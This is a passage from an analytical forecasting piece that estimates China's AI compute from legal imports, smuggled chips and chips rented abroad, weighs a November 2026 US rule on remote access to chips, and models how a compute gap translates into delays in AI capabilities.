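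The question is open for the 2030s, and the first useful evidence should come in 2027. Huawei's stockpile of HBM will be gone, and CXMT should be starting 55,000 HBM wafers a month by the end of that year. If Huawei's output holds steady or grows using only Chinese memory, the industry is developing faster than the model allows, and the objection becomes stronger. If output drops, the size of the drop would show how much the boom of 2025 and 2026 depended on foreign parts. After that, the most useful evidence will be the yield of the first stacked Ascends. Lithography controls gave Huawei the reason to try stacking older circuits, and they would lose much of their force if it could reach competitive densities that way.

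## Smuggled chips and chips rented abroad

Smuggled chips and chips rented abroad may together supply about half of the AI compute that Chinese companies use, so estimating the controls' effect requires a figure for each. Both figures have to be estimated, because smugglers don't report their sales and cloud companies don't disclose how much computing power they rent to Chinese customers.

Forecasters estimate the total number of smuggled chips by adding up the chips in known cases and dividing by the share of the total they guess those chips represent. Because the share is a guess, they give it a range and run a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeats the calculation thousands of times with values drawn at random from that range. They usually report the median of the resulting totals and a 90% interval, which leaves out the lowest and highest 5%.

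### Smuggling seen from the export side

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses two methods to estimate how much computing power smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. One counts the chips that American indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025 allege were diverted from the legal supply chain, leaving out shipments known to have failed. The total is about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e.

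Two cases make up nearly 90% of that computing power. American prosecutors allege that employees of Supermicro, a server maker, diverted $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, about 141,000 H100e. The other case involves about 111,000 H100e and concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's data centres. The missing 50,000 may be in China or elsewhere.

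Courts have yet to rule on most of these allegations, and some of the chips may never have arrived. The Supermicro indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth of servers to China, although other passages suggest that at least half of the $2.5 billion got there. Epoch AI therefore lets the Supermicro figure vary between half and all of the alleged amount, and the Megaspeed figure between zero and 50,000 chips. It also multiplies everything by a factor for the accuracy of the reports, with a median of 80%. The last step is to divide by the detection rate, which is the share of all smuggling that has come to light:

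smuggled compute = (alleged compute × share that is real and reached China) ÷ detection rate

A simplified version takes the middle of each range. Three quarters of the Supermicro figure is about 106,000 H100e, half of the Megaspeed figure is about 55,000, and the small cases add 30,000. That makes 191,000, or 153,000 after the 80% discount. The total then depends on the detection rate:

| Detection rate | Compute smuggled through 2025 (H100e) |
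|---|---|
| 10% | 1,530,000 |
| 25% | 612,000 |
| 80% | 191,000 |

Epoch AI's full simulation of the export side has a median of about 530,000 H100e and a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. The ends are close to the top and bottom rows of the table, so the detection rate accounts for most of the uncertainty.

Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI's median estimate of about 25% draws on detection rates for tax evasion (about 25%) and corporate fraud (about 33%). It expects chip smuggling to be easier to detect than drug smuggling because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier deliveries. This approach is reasonable, but it relies on analogy, and the estimated total of smuggled chips is very sensitive to the detection rate. Epoch AI's main text gives a range of 10% to 80% for that rate, while a note gives 10% to 60%.

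The detection rate can also change. If prosecutors get better at catching smugglers, public cases may rise even as smuggling falls. A forecaster who kept dividing the number of cases by 25% would wrongly conclude that smuggling had grown.

### Smuggling seen from the Chinese market

Epoch AI's other method estimates sales inside China, where selling export-controlled chips is legal and vendors advertise openly. It multiplies the number of vendors by the number of chips each sells in a year. The *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors in July 2024, and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops a month later. One vendor told the *Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000.

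Epoch AI assumes that there were 38 to 150 vendors of smuggled chips in 2024, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. This approach follows an earlier model by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Near the middle of these ranges, 75 vendors selling 1,600 chips each would sell 120,000 in a year. Epoch AI also assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such vendors and that end users arrange the rest themselves, which brings the total to about 146,000. The vendors would sell fewer than 8,000 chips if both inputs were at the bottom of their ranges, and 1.8 million if both were at the top.

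The width of the estimated range depends partly on whether vendors' sales rise and fall together. Treating each vendor's sales as independent would make the range far too narrow, because high and low sales would average out across 75 vendors, while using a single random draw for all of them would make it too wide. Epoch AI therefore used one random factor for the whole market and another for each vendor.

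Smuggling in 2025 is harder to estimate because reporters published fewer vendor counts that year, so Epoch AI widened its range to between 20 and 200 vendors. In April, the US government stopped sales of the H20, which gave Chinese buyers another reason to turn to smugglers. The *Financial Times* reported that they bought over $1 billion worth of banned chips in about three months, nearly $400 million of it from one seller. For that period, Epoch AI allows for vendors each selling at a rate of up to 40,000 chips a year.

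This side of the model gives a median of about 700,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI then averages the two sides draw by draw, giving more weight to the export side because indictments contain specific quantities. The combined estimate is 660,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. About three quarters of the estimated total arrived in 2025.

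Averaging raises the combined median because both distributions have a long upper tail, so the combined figure is closer to the market side even though that side has less weight. Averaging also narrows the interval and puts its lower end above that of either side. The narrower interval would be justified if the two methods made independent errors, but they share some of their evidence. For example, Epoch AI can't tell how many of the chips that the *Financial Times* saw on sale had come through the alleged Supermicro scheme. A lower end nearer 200,000 would be safer.

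The central estimate is that smuggled chips account for about a third of the AI computing power inside China and 3% of the world's. At the upper end of the interval, they would account for more than half of China's.

### Do other estimates agree?

Grunewald and Fist estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a 90% interval from 20,000 to 800,000. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese politics and technology, used that figure for 2024 and ran its own simulation for 2025. It estimated a total of 452,000 H100 equivalents for the two years, with an interval from about 194,000 to 1.3 million.

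Much of the difference from Epoch AI's 660,000 comes from assumptions about which chips were smuggled. Epoch AI's estimate of the number of chips is only about 23% higher than CNAS's and ChinaTalk's figures combined. But Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips made up about half of what was smuggled in 2025, and a Blackwell B200 counts as about 2.5 H100e.

The three estimates are not fully independent, because ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both built on the CNAS model. All three also rely on a small number of news reports, so one new report can change an estimate a lot. When prosecutors announced the Supermicro case, ChinaTalk raised its median estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

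Trade statistics provide evidence of smuggling that doesn't depend on anyone getting caught. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If the missing $3.2 billion consisted of AI servers with as much computing power per dollar as those in the Supermicro case, it would be about 180,000 H100e, or a little over a quarter of Epoch AI's central estimate. That is a plausible share for one country. But countries' trade records often disagree for reasons unrelated to smuggling, and the figures don't show what the shipments contained, so the gap is better evidence that large-scale smuggling exists than it is for any particular total.

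In December 2026, SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the chip industry, made a much larger claim. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) write in *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. They point out that China reports server imports from Taiwan worth 75 times what Taiwan reports sending to China. They acknowledge that part of this gap arises because China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it ships them first. Ordinary servers that pass through a third country therefore widen the gap too.

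Their evidence on prices is better. The servers that reached China from Indonesia and Malaysia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than an ordinary server costs. Nanos and colleagues put the value of this trade in 2026 at at least about $11 billion. At the Supermicro ratio, that would be around 620,000 H100e in one year, nearly as much as Epoch AI's central estimate for the previous two years combined. The conversion is rough because both prices and chips have changed.

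Outsiders can check the trade figures but not the 1.5 gigawatts, because the data behind that figure is part of a product that SemiAnalysis sells and advertises in the same article. The firm therefore has an interest in showing that its data reveals something others have missed. The claim may still be right, but this is a reason to give it less weight than a model with published inputs.

Gigawatts also have to be converted into computing power, and the conversion depends on the chips. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* describes a Malaysian data centre with 584,000 H100e on 473 megawatts, or about 1.2 million H100e per gigawatt. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* lists 81,000 H100e on 170 megawatts at Huawei's site, or less than half a million per gigawatt. (The 81,000 is also lower than the 105,000 implied by Epoch AI's comparison of the site with Colossus 2.) At these ratios, 1.5 gigawatts could supply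 anywhere from 0.7 to 1.9 million H100e. The higher figure is more likely if most of the chips are Blackwells, and the lower one if the 1.5 gigawatts includes cooling as well as servers. Since the claim also appears to cover 2026, it may not conflict with Epoch AI's estimate.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that he now believes people are smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips, PBS News reported. After his testimony, the argument is mostly about how much smuggling there is.

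### Why Chinese companies could rent what they couldn't buy

Remote access was legal because BIS did not count it as an export. The bureau took this position in a January 2009 opinion and confirmed it in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a law firm's guide to the new rule. In 2009, few people thought of rented computing as a strategic resource. After 2022, the bureau's position allowed a company in Shanghai to rent access to Nvidia chips that it could not legally be sold.

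Tan (2026) writes in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* that BIS could have restricted rentals from data centres in third countries by attaching conditions to the export of the chips, but hadn't done so. It has much less power over data centres in the United States, because a sale to a company operating there is not an export, even if the company has a foreign parent. Tan thinks Chinese companies have mostly preferred third countries because American intelligence agencies can see more of what happens in the United States.

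Some of the deals are public. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, and Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Many of the region's contracts run for five to seven years.

A Chinese company's foreign subsidiary can also buy chips and install them abroad. This has required a licence since November 2023, but after the Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, many companies acted as if the requirement no longer applied. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that the requirement was still in force. By then, hundreds of thousands of banned chips may have reached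 such subsidiaries, according to industry estimates that Asia Times attributes to Reuters. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate excludes these chips because it covers only hardware that physically entered China. Estimates of rented compute may or may not include them, so a forecaster can easily miss them or count them twice.

### How much compute Chinese companies rent

King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, sets an upper bound by subtraction. The main designers sold about 20 million H100e of AI chips from 2022 to 2025. About 16 million remain after excluding chips that went to China or to companies that don't offer cloud services. King then subtracts the some 5 million that American frontier labs use, looks more closely at the smaller buyers, and arrives at an upper bound of about 9 million H100e that anyone could rent. The lower bound, about 670,000 H100e, comes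 from rentals that journalists and companies have reported.

The upper bound, nine million H100e, is more than thirteen times the lower one. It is the size of the whole rental market, which also serves every other customer in the world, so Chinese companies can't be using all of it. King considers a figure near the lower bound more likely. That figure could still be too low, since it relies on reported deals, and neither customers nor providers have much reason to publicise them.

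ChinaTalk estimated a range of sizes for each known project, then multiplied the total to account for undiscovered ones. The multiplier serves the same purpose as the detection rate in the smuggling model and is based on equally little data. The simulation has a median of about 1.03 million H100e, with a range from 600,000 to 1.8 million. The largest uncertainty is a cluster that the American cloud company Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia.

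The DayOne Nusajaya data centre, also in Johor, has 584,000 H100e, nearly as much as King's lower bound. Epoch AI doesn't know who owns the chips. Depending on the tenants, the site could add nothing to China's total or hundreds of thousands of H100e.

Alibaba and ByteDance have used chips rented abroad for large training runs. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can do this, because of the delay in sending data over long distances, but that seems wrong to me. The chips in a training run exchange data constantly inside the data centre, and the engineers' distance from it matters little. A ChinaTalk reader suggested that Chinese limits on sending user data abroad are a bigger obstacle, which is more plausible.

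Tan also questions whether individual rentals are large enough to matter. INF Tech's 2,300 chips are enough to adapt an existing model but far too few to train a frontier one. So a national total in H100e is, by itself, a poor guide to whether a country's developers can train frontier models.

### The rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced restrictions on remote access to advanced chips. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, so it took effect on publication three days later, while BIS accepts comments until 19 January 2027.

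Anyone who exports advanced chips, or passes them on abroad, now needs a licence if they know that a data centre in any foreign country will use them to provide a significant amount of compute to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a legal analysis, gives the threshold for a significant amount as a total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million, or about 760 H100s.

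This threshold is very low compared with what frontier training requires. A run the size of Grok 4's would take 760 H100s more than 50 years. INF Tech's Blackwell chips amount to seven or eight times the threshold, and Tencent's 15,000 B200s to nearly fifty times. Data centres that share their work over a network count as one, so an operator can't stay below the threshold by spreading a large cluster over connected buildings. A data centre that bought its chips for other customers needs a licence if it later starts to serve Chinese ones above the threshold.

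Data centres that were already providing this much compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". This is a serious threat to an operator that depends on new Nvidia chips every year, but less so to one that plans to keep its existing chips until they wear out.

The rule also requires a licence for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. The licence requirement is aimed at smuggling as much as at rentals, because the government can now examine a buyer before the chips leave. The rule also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to have their chips made abroad, and it formally cancels the AI Diffusion Rule.

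Suppliers reacted quickly. Nanos and colleagues, citing the Korean news site Chosun Biz, write that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they could not deliver servers already on order. Data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and banks had put loans for such projects on hold. These reports date from the first two and a half weeks, so they mostly concern new capacity. The effect on existing rentals should appear after February and will depend on how many licences BIS grants.

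### What the rule leaves open

Chinese companies can still use data centres in the United States and, according to Nanos and colleagues, can build their own there. Tan had warned in May that a rule covering only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese customers to move to American ones. If they do, the rule will reduce China's compute by less than the drop in Southeast Asia suggests, but American agencies will see more of what Chinese developers are doing.

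The licence requirement also doesn't apply to commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses what a shopper or social media user sees next. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, has an obvious legitimate use for this exemption. But recommender systems and language models can run on the same chips, so someone has to check which one a customer is running. Cloud providers generally say they don't monitor their customers' work, although they have the technical means to.

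The rule is also hard to enforce. The licence requirement depends on what the exporter or operator knows, and layers of companies may hide the real customer. US government auditors have found that checking hardware exports alone already strains the resources of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The bureau may not have wanted the rule either. Its official announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who took this as evidence that the Commerce Department had resisted publication to the end. The department must now decide on the licences case by case.

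Congress may close the American route with the Remote Access Security Act, which would define remote access to controlled chips as an export. That would give BIS authority over data centres in the United States and abroad, with civil and criminal penalties. An earlier version passed the House in 2024 but stalled in the Senate. A revised version has also passed the House and was still pending in early December 2026. BIS would still have to write rules before the act restricted anything.

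Supporters of such limits argue that banning the sale of a chip makes no sense if the same customer can use it over the internet. Tan also sets out the arguments against them. The United States can use the threat of cutting off rentals only once, and using it would give China another reason to replace American chips. Strict checks on customers would also raise costs for data centres in Southeast Asia, which might then buy Chinese hardware, though Huawei has few chips to spare for export.

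Retaliation matters most for a forecast because it could lead the United States to withdraw the rule. In 2025, the United States extended its controls to companies with majority Chinese ownership. China restricted rare earth exports, partly in response, and both governments then suspended their measures for a year. A forecaster should therefore allow for the possibility that the November rule will have been withdrawn, or will have many exceptions, by the end of 2027.

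### What this does to an estimate of China's compute

ChinaTalk's estimate of the compute available to Chinese companies at the end of 2025 puts the visible and hidden sources side by side:

| Source | Middle estimate (H100e) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Chinese production | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1,345,000 |
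| Remote access | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2,842,000 | 1,800,000 to 4,800,000 |

Smuggling and remote access make up 52% of the middle estimate but account for about 90% of the variance in the total, assuming that the four errors are independent and that the width of each interval is a fair guide to its error. Better data on Huawei's production would therefore barely narrow the range.

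The interval for the total is probably too wide, because its ends are the sums of the four low ends and the four high ends. The total would be that extreme only if all four estimates were wrong in the same direction. If their errors are independent, a rough calculation gives an interval of 2.2 to 4.0 million H100e. The right interval may lie between these two, because lax enforcement would make both smuggling and illicit renting more common. Using Epoch AI's smuggling figure instead of ChinaTalk's raises the middle estimate to about 3.05 million.

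The demand-side version of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a companion article, estimates the total from what Chinese companies need to train and run their models, and also arrives at about 2.8 million H100e. The close match is partly luck, because changing one of its assumptions about the whole chip fleet by one percentage point moves the result by about 186,000 H100e. An error of five points would move it by nearly a million.

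A ChinaTalk reader pointed to a speech on a Chinese government website that put China's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations a second). If that figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to the 1.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk places inside China. If it is for 8-bit arithmetic, it equals only half as many. It isn't clear whether the official count includes smuggled chips.

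Stricter enforcement would affect smuggled and rented chips differently. Stopping smuggling in 2027 would prevent new additions but leave the chips already in China, though these might wear out faster because Nvidia won't service them. A data centre can cut off a rental customer in a day, so a strictly enforced remote-access rule could reduce the compute available to Chinese developers almost at once, unlike any control on chip sales.

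The size of that reduction depends on how much capacity Chinese companies rent abroad, which nobody knows. Suppose the rule ends 80% of rentals in third countries and half of the lost capacity moves to American data centres, so that Chinese companies lose 40% of what they rented. Using King's lower bound of 670,000 H100e, they would lose about 270,000, or 11% of the total with the other sources at their middle values. Using the top of ChinaTalk's range, they would lose 720,000, or 20%.

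## From less compute to later capabilities

A rule that cut Chinese developers' compute by 20% would set their models back by about five weeks, and an 11% cut would set them back by less than three. These figures come from a short formula that converts a gap in compute into a gap in time. They depend on growth rates that researchers know only roughly, and on whether Chinese developers can use the leading developers' methods.

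### The lag formula

Suppose that the leader's effective compute grows by a factor G each year and that the follower always has 1/R of it. If the leader starts with an amount E, then after t years it has E × G^t and the follower has E × G^t ÷ R. The leader had that smaller amount L years earlier, when its effective compute was lower by a factor of G^L. So G^L equals R, and taking logarithms gives the lag in years:

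L = ln R ÷ ln G

G is the growth in physical compute multiplied by the growth in algorithmic efficiency. Growth in physical compute can be approximated by the growth in quarterly chip sales, which is 2.5 times a year. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimated algorithmic growth at about 3.5 times a year in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. G is then 8.75, so a tenfold gap gives a lag of ln(10)/ln(8.75) = 2.30/2.17 = 1.06 years, or 12.7 months. A threefold gap gives 6.1 months.

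Because the lag depends on the logarithm of compute, each further loss of the same proportion of chips adds the same number of months. A control that removes two thirds of a country's compute sets it back 6.1 months. To delay it by another 6.1 months, the control would have to remove two thirds of the remaining compute.

Other growth rates are at least as defensible. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in frontier training runs grows 5 times a year. That rate is closer to the quantity in the formula than growth in chip sales is, though it can't exceed growth in chip supply forever. The rate for algorithms is much less certain. The 95% interval of Whitfill and colleagues runs from about 2 to 37 times a year, and *The Closing Window* (2026), which discusses limits on AI training, cites published estimates from 3 to 60. The table below also uses Epoch AI's best guess of 10 and the ends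 of its interval, 2 and 50.

| Compute growth per year | Algorithmic progress per year | G | Lag for a tenfold gap | Lag for a threefold gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2 | 5 | 17.2 months | 8.2 months |
| 2.5 | 3.5 | 8.75 | 12.7 months | 6.1 months |
| 5 | 3.5 | 17.5 | 9.7 months | 4.6 months |
| 5 | 10 | 50 | 7.1 months | 3.4 months |
| 5 | 50 | 250 | 5.0 months | 2.4 months |

The fourth row uses the newest central estimates, and its lags are little more than half those in the second. Faster progress shortens the lag because the leader passes through each level of compute more quickly. It doesn't improve the follower's models relative to the leader's at a given date, because with a tenfold gap the leader has ten times the effective compute in every row.

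R should be the gap in compute behind each side's best models. Using the fourteenfold gap between Huawei's Horinger data centre and Colossus 2 gives a lag of 14.6 months at a G of 8.75, or 8.1 months at a G of 50. But neither owner has to use its whole site for one training run, and a developer may have other sites. National totals have a similar problem. The five weeks in the example above hold only if developers cut their frontier projects by the same 20% as everything else, and they might cut back on serving users first.

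### When the gap keeps widening

Controls may also make a follower's compute grow more slowly. Suppose it grows 1.5 times a year against the leader's 2.5, while both sides use the same algorithms. The gap then widens by a factor of 2.5 ÷ 1.5, or 1.67, each year. Putting that factor into the formula gives

ln 1.67 ÷ ln 8.75 = 0.24 years

so the lag lengthens by about 2.8 months every year. A follower that started 12.7 months behind would be about 21 months behind after three years. At the newer rates, with the leader's compute growing 5 times a year, algorithms improving tenfold and the follower's compute growing 3 times a year, the gap widens by the same factor but the lag lengthens by only 1.6 months a year.

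When the gap is widening, the follower's lag also depends on whether it is measured backward or forward in time. A follower with a tenfold gap today has what the leader had 12.7 months ago. To reach what the leader has today, the follower must grow tenfold at its own pace of 1.5 × 3.5 = 5.25 times a year, which takes 16.7 months. A forecaster who wants to know when China will match a particular American model needs the 16.7-month figure.

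A follower whose compute doesn't grow can still reach today's frontier if methods improve, though the leader would have moved on by then. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3.5 each year, a follower with a tenth of the compute needed today would get there in 22 months. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates how fast this requirement falls for capabilities that have already been achieved. At its upper figure of 60 times a year, the same follower would need less than seven months.

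### Shared methods

The formula is most sensitive to the assumption that both sides have the same algorithms at the same time. If the follower gets new methods late, its effective compute falls short by more than the gap in chips. With algorithms improving by a factor of 3.5 a year, a six-month delay leaves the follower with methods that are 1.9 times less efficient, which adds 3.5 months to the lag at a G of 8.75.

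The same method may help a smaller developer less than a larger one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM network it replaced. According to Epoch AI's account, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. The study estimates that two changes whose benefits grow with scale could account for most of the algorithmic progress between 2017 and 2023: the switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

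If this is right, much of what looks like algorithmic progress comes from running the same few methods with more compute. In the extreme case where all of it does, the leader's older models were weaker only because they used less compute, and better algorithms do nothing to shorten the lag. The growth rate for algorithms then drops out:

L = ln R ÷ ln g

where g is the growth in physical compute alone. A tenfold gap becomes a lag of 30 months at 2.5 times a year, or 17 months at 5 times a year.

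The extreme case is unlikely. The study extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP from experiments that went only up to 10¹⁸, and it took its figure for better data from other research. Epoch AI also points out that capabilities improved over the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does. Still, the simple formula fairly clearly understates the lag. For a follower that copies every method at once, a tenfold gap probably means a lag of 13 to 30 months at the slower rate of compute growth, or 7 to 17 months at the faster one. The lower end of each range comes from the simple formula and the upper end from the extreme case.

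### A model of slower compute growth

The lag formula takes algorithmic progress as given. That assumption may be reasonable for a follower that can read the leader's papers, but not for the frontier as a whole, because frontier labs have to discover new methods themselves and need compute to test them. Whitfill and colleagues built a model that includes compute's effect on algorithmic progress.

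Capability is measured here by time horizon, the length of task that an AI agent can complete at a given success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. The data come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. In the original dataset, which covers mostly software tasks, the horizon at 50% success doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, according to an update to the measure (METR, 2026).

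The first equation says that the horizon, Y, depends only on effective compute:

Y = F(A × C)

C is training compute and A is the efficiency of the algorithms. F can have any smooth shape. The second equation comes from the economics of innovation and describes how fast algorithms improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is experiment compute, the compute used to test ideas. The exponent λ measures how much progress increases with more experiments. The exponent β is positive, so each further percentage improvement takes more experiments than the last.

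By the second equation, the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. If E grows steadily, the growth rate of A can stay constant only when E^λ and A^β grow equally fast, so β times the growth rate of A must equal λ times the growth rate of E. The growth rate of algorithms therefore settles at λ/β times that of experiment compute. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that this adjustment has a half-life of only months at compute's current growth rate.

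The first equation implies that the horizon's growth is the combined growth of C and A, multiplied by an elasticity, ε, which is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1%. If training and experiments keep constant shares of a developer's research compute, both grow at the same rate as the total, and the result is

growth of Y = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

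Growth here means the rate of change of the logarithm, so if a quantity quadruples every year, halving its growth means it doubles every year.

Horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. If the elasticity had been falling, horizon growth would have slowed even as compute grew steadily. Whitfill and colleagues conclude that the elasticity is constant, so horizon growth is proportional to compute growth. If compute growth halves, the horizon doubles every 14 months instead of every 7.

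The inference depends on the second equation. Two steady trends aren't enough to show that one causes the other, and the elasticity could also be constant if algorithms improved for reasons unrelated to compute. In that case, slower compute growth would delay capabilities less than the model predicts.

### The test on Llama and Qwen

Whitfill and colleagues used two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, to test whether the elasticity is constant. The models within each family differ in size but use nearly the same methods, so A is fixed and only C varies. They inferred most of the models' time horizons from scores on other benchmarks. They also ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

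If the elasticity is constant, a plot of log horizon against log training compute should give straight, parallel lines for both families. A fit with a single slope for all 30 data points had an R² of 0.906, where 1 would mean the points fit such lines exactly. But the curves flattened for the largest models.

Part of the flattening may occur because Meta trained the Llama models with 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters on the same text, so the larger ones had much less data per parameter. Whitfill and colleagues corrected for this by replacing each model's compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same prediction error. This raised the R² to 0.949 and gave an elasticity of about 0.45. At that elasticity, a developer using the same methods with a tenth of the training compute would get a model whose time horizon is about 2.8 times shorter.

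The fit covers about four orders of magnitude of compute, but it comes from only two model families. It also tests only the first equation. Because the methods were held fixed, the fit can't show whether more experiments produce better algorithms, and in the model that link accounts for nearly half of the long-run damage from a compute shortage.

### How long the delays are

A slowdown delays distant milestones more than near ones. Suppose the best agents can do five-hour tasks, and the milestone is a task that takes a working month, about 167 hours. That is roughly five doublings away, or 35 months at seven months per doubling. If compute growth halves today, those five doublings take 70 months, so the milestone arrives 35 months late. A milestone eight doublings away would arrive 56 months late.

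Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on press reports of OpenAI's projected spending on compute up to 2030. They assumed that spending then keeps growing at the rate projected for the final year, and that the amount of computation a dollar buys keeps increasing at its past rate. Under these assumptions, OpenAI's compute stays close to its old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly.

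Agents would reach one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 if the old trend continued. At 80% reliability, they would reach the same milestone seven years later than the trend implies. This delay is longer because the tasks agents can complete at 80% reliability start out shorter, so more of the remaining doublings in task length fall in the period of slow growth.

If the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data is real, the delays get longer. When Whitfill and colleagues repeated the forecast with an elasticity that falls as compute grows, the delay for one-week tasks at 50% reliability rose from two years to seven. They can't tell from their data whether this modelling choice is right.

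In the scenario, compute growth slows for financial reasons rather than because of export controls, but the model works the same way whatever the cause. A forecaster can enter a projection of Chinese compute under controls to estimate when capabilities would arrive, but the model overstates the delay if Chinese labs can borrow methods from abroad instead of relying on their own experiments.

### Progress since the forecast

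The forecast's dates are already out of date because horizons have doubled faster than every seven months. On METR's revised tasks from January 2026, the doubling time since 2023 was about 131 days, or a little over four months. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, describes predicting a 24-hour horizon for the end of the year. By March, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 already had a horizon of about 12 hours, compared with about five for the model it replaced less than three months earlier.

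If time horizons keep doubling every 131 days from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026, agents will reach one-month tasks at 50% reliability in mid-2027. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, but even starting from 5.3 hours, agents would reach one-month tasks before the end of 2027. That is before OpenAI's projected slowdown begins, so the slowdown would not delay this milestone. The four-year delay applies to capabilities about as far beyond 2028 as one-month tasks seemed from 2025.

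The acceleration is also a problem for the theory. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index of capability. The frontier on this index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year before. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), who developed the method behind the index in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found that such capability scores closely track the logarithm of the time horizon (R² = 0.85). So the logarithm of the horizon has probably been growing about twice as fast as before. Under strict proportionality, the growth of compute would have to have sped up by the same factor, but there is no public evidence that it did.

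One can defend the model by treating reasoning as a single large improvement in method. Labs began to train models to work through problems step by step, starting with very little compute, and for a time they could increase that part of their training much faster than the total. Growth would then fall back towards the old rate. Epoch AI also found the speed-up mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so it is narrower than the index suggests. But METR's tasks measure software work, so a theory of time horizons has to account for the speed-up there. The proportional rule looks more reliable for the average over many years than for any particular two-year period.

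There is no sign yet of the slowdown. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You of Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's spending is growing 4x per year and OpenAI's 3x. Chips deliver about 1.5 times as much performance per dollar each year, so Anthropic's budget buys roughly 6 times as much compute each year and OpenAI's roughly 4.5 times as much. Some of the money pays for serving users, so research compute may be growing more slowly.

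Measuring time horizons has also become harder. METR's revised set has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only 5 of them and estimated the times for the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated how uncertainty in these human times affects the results. Doubling times changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At one doubling every seven months, an error that large would move the date of any milestone by more than eight months. It would have much less effect on the delay from slower compute growth, which depends mainly on the doubling time.

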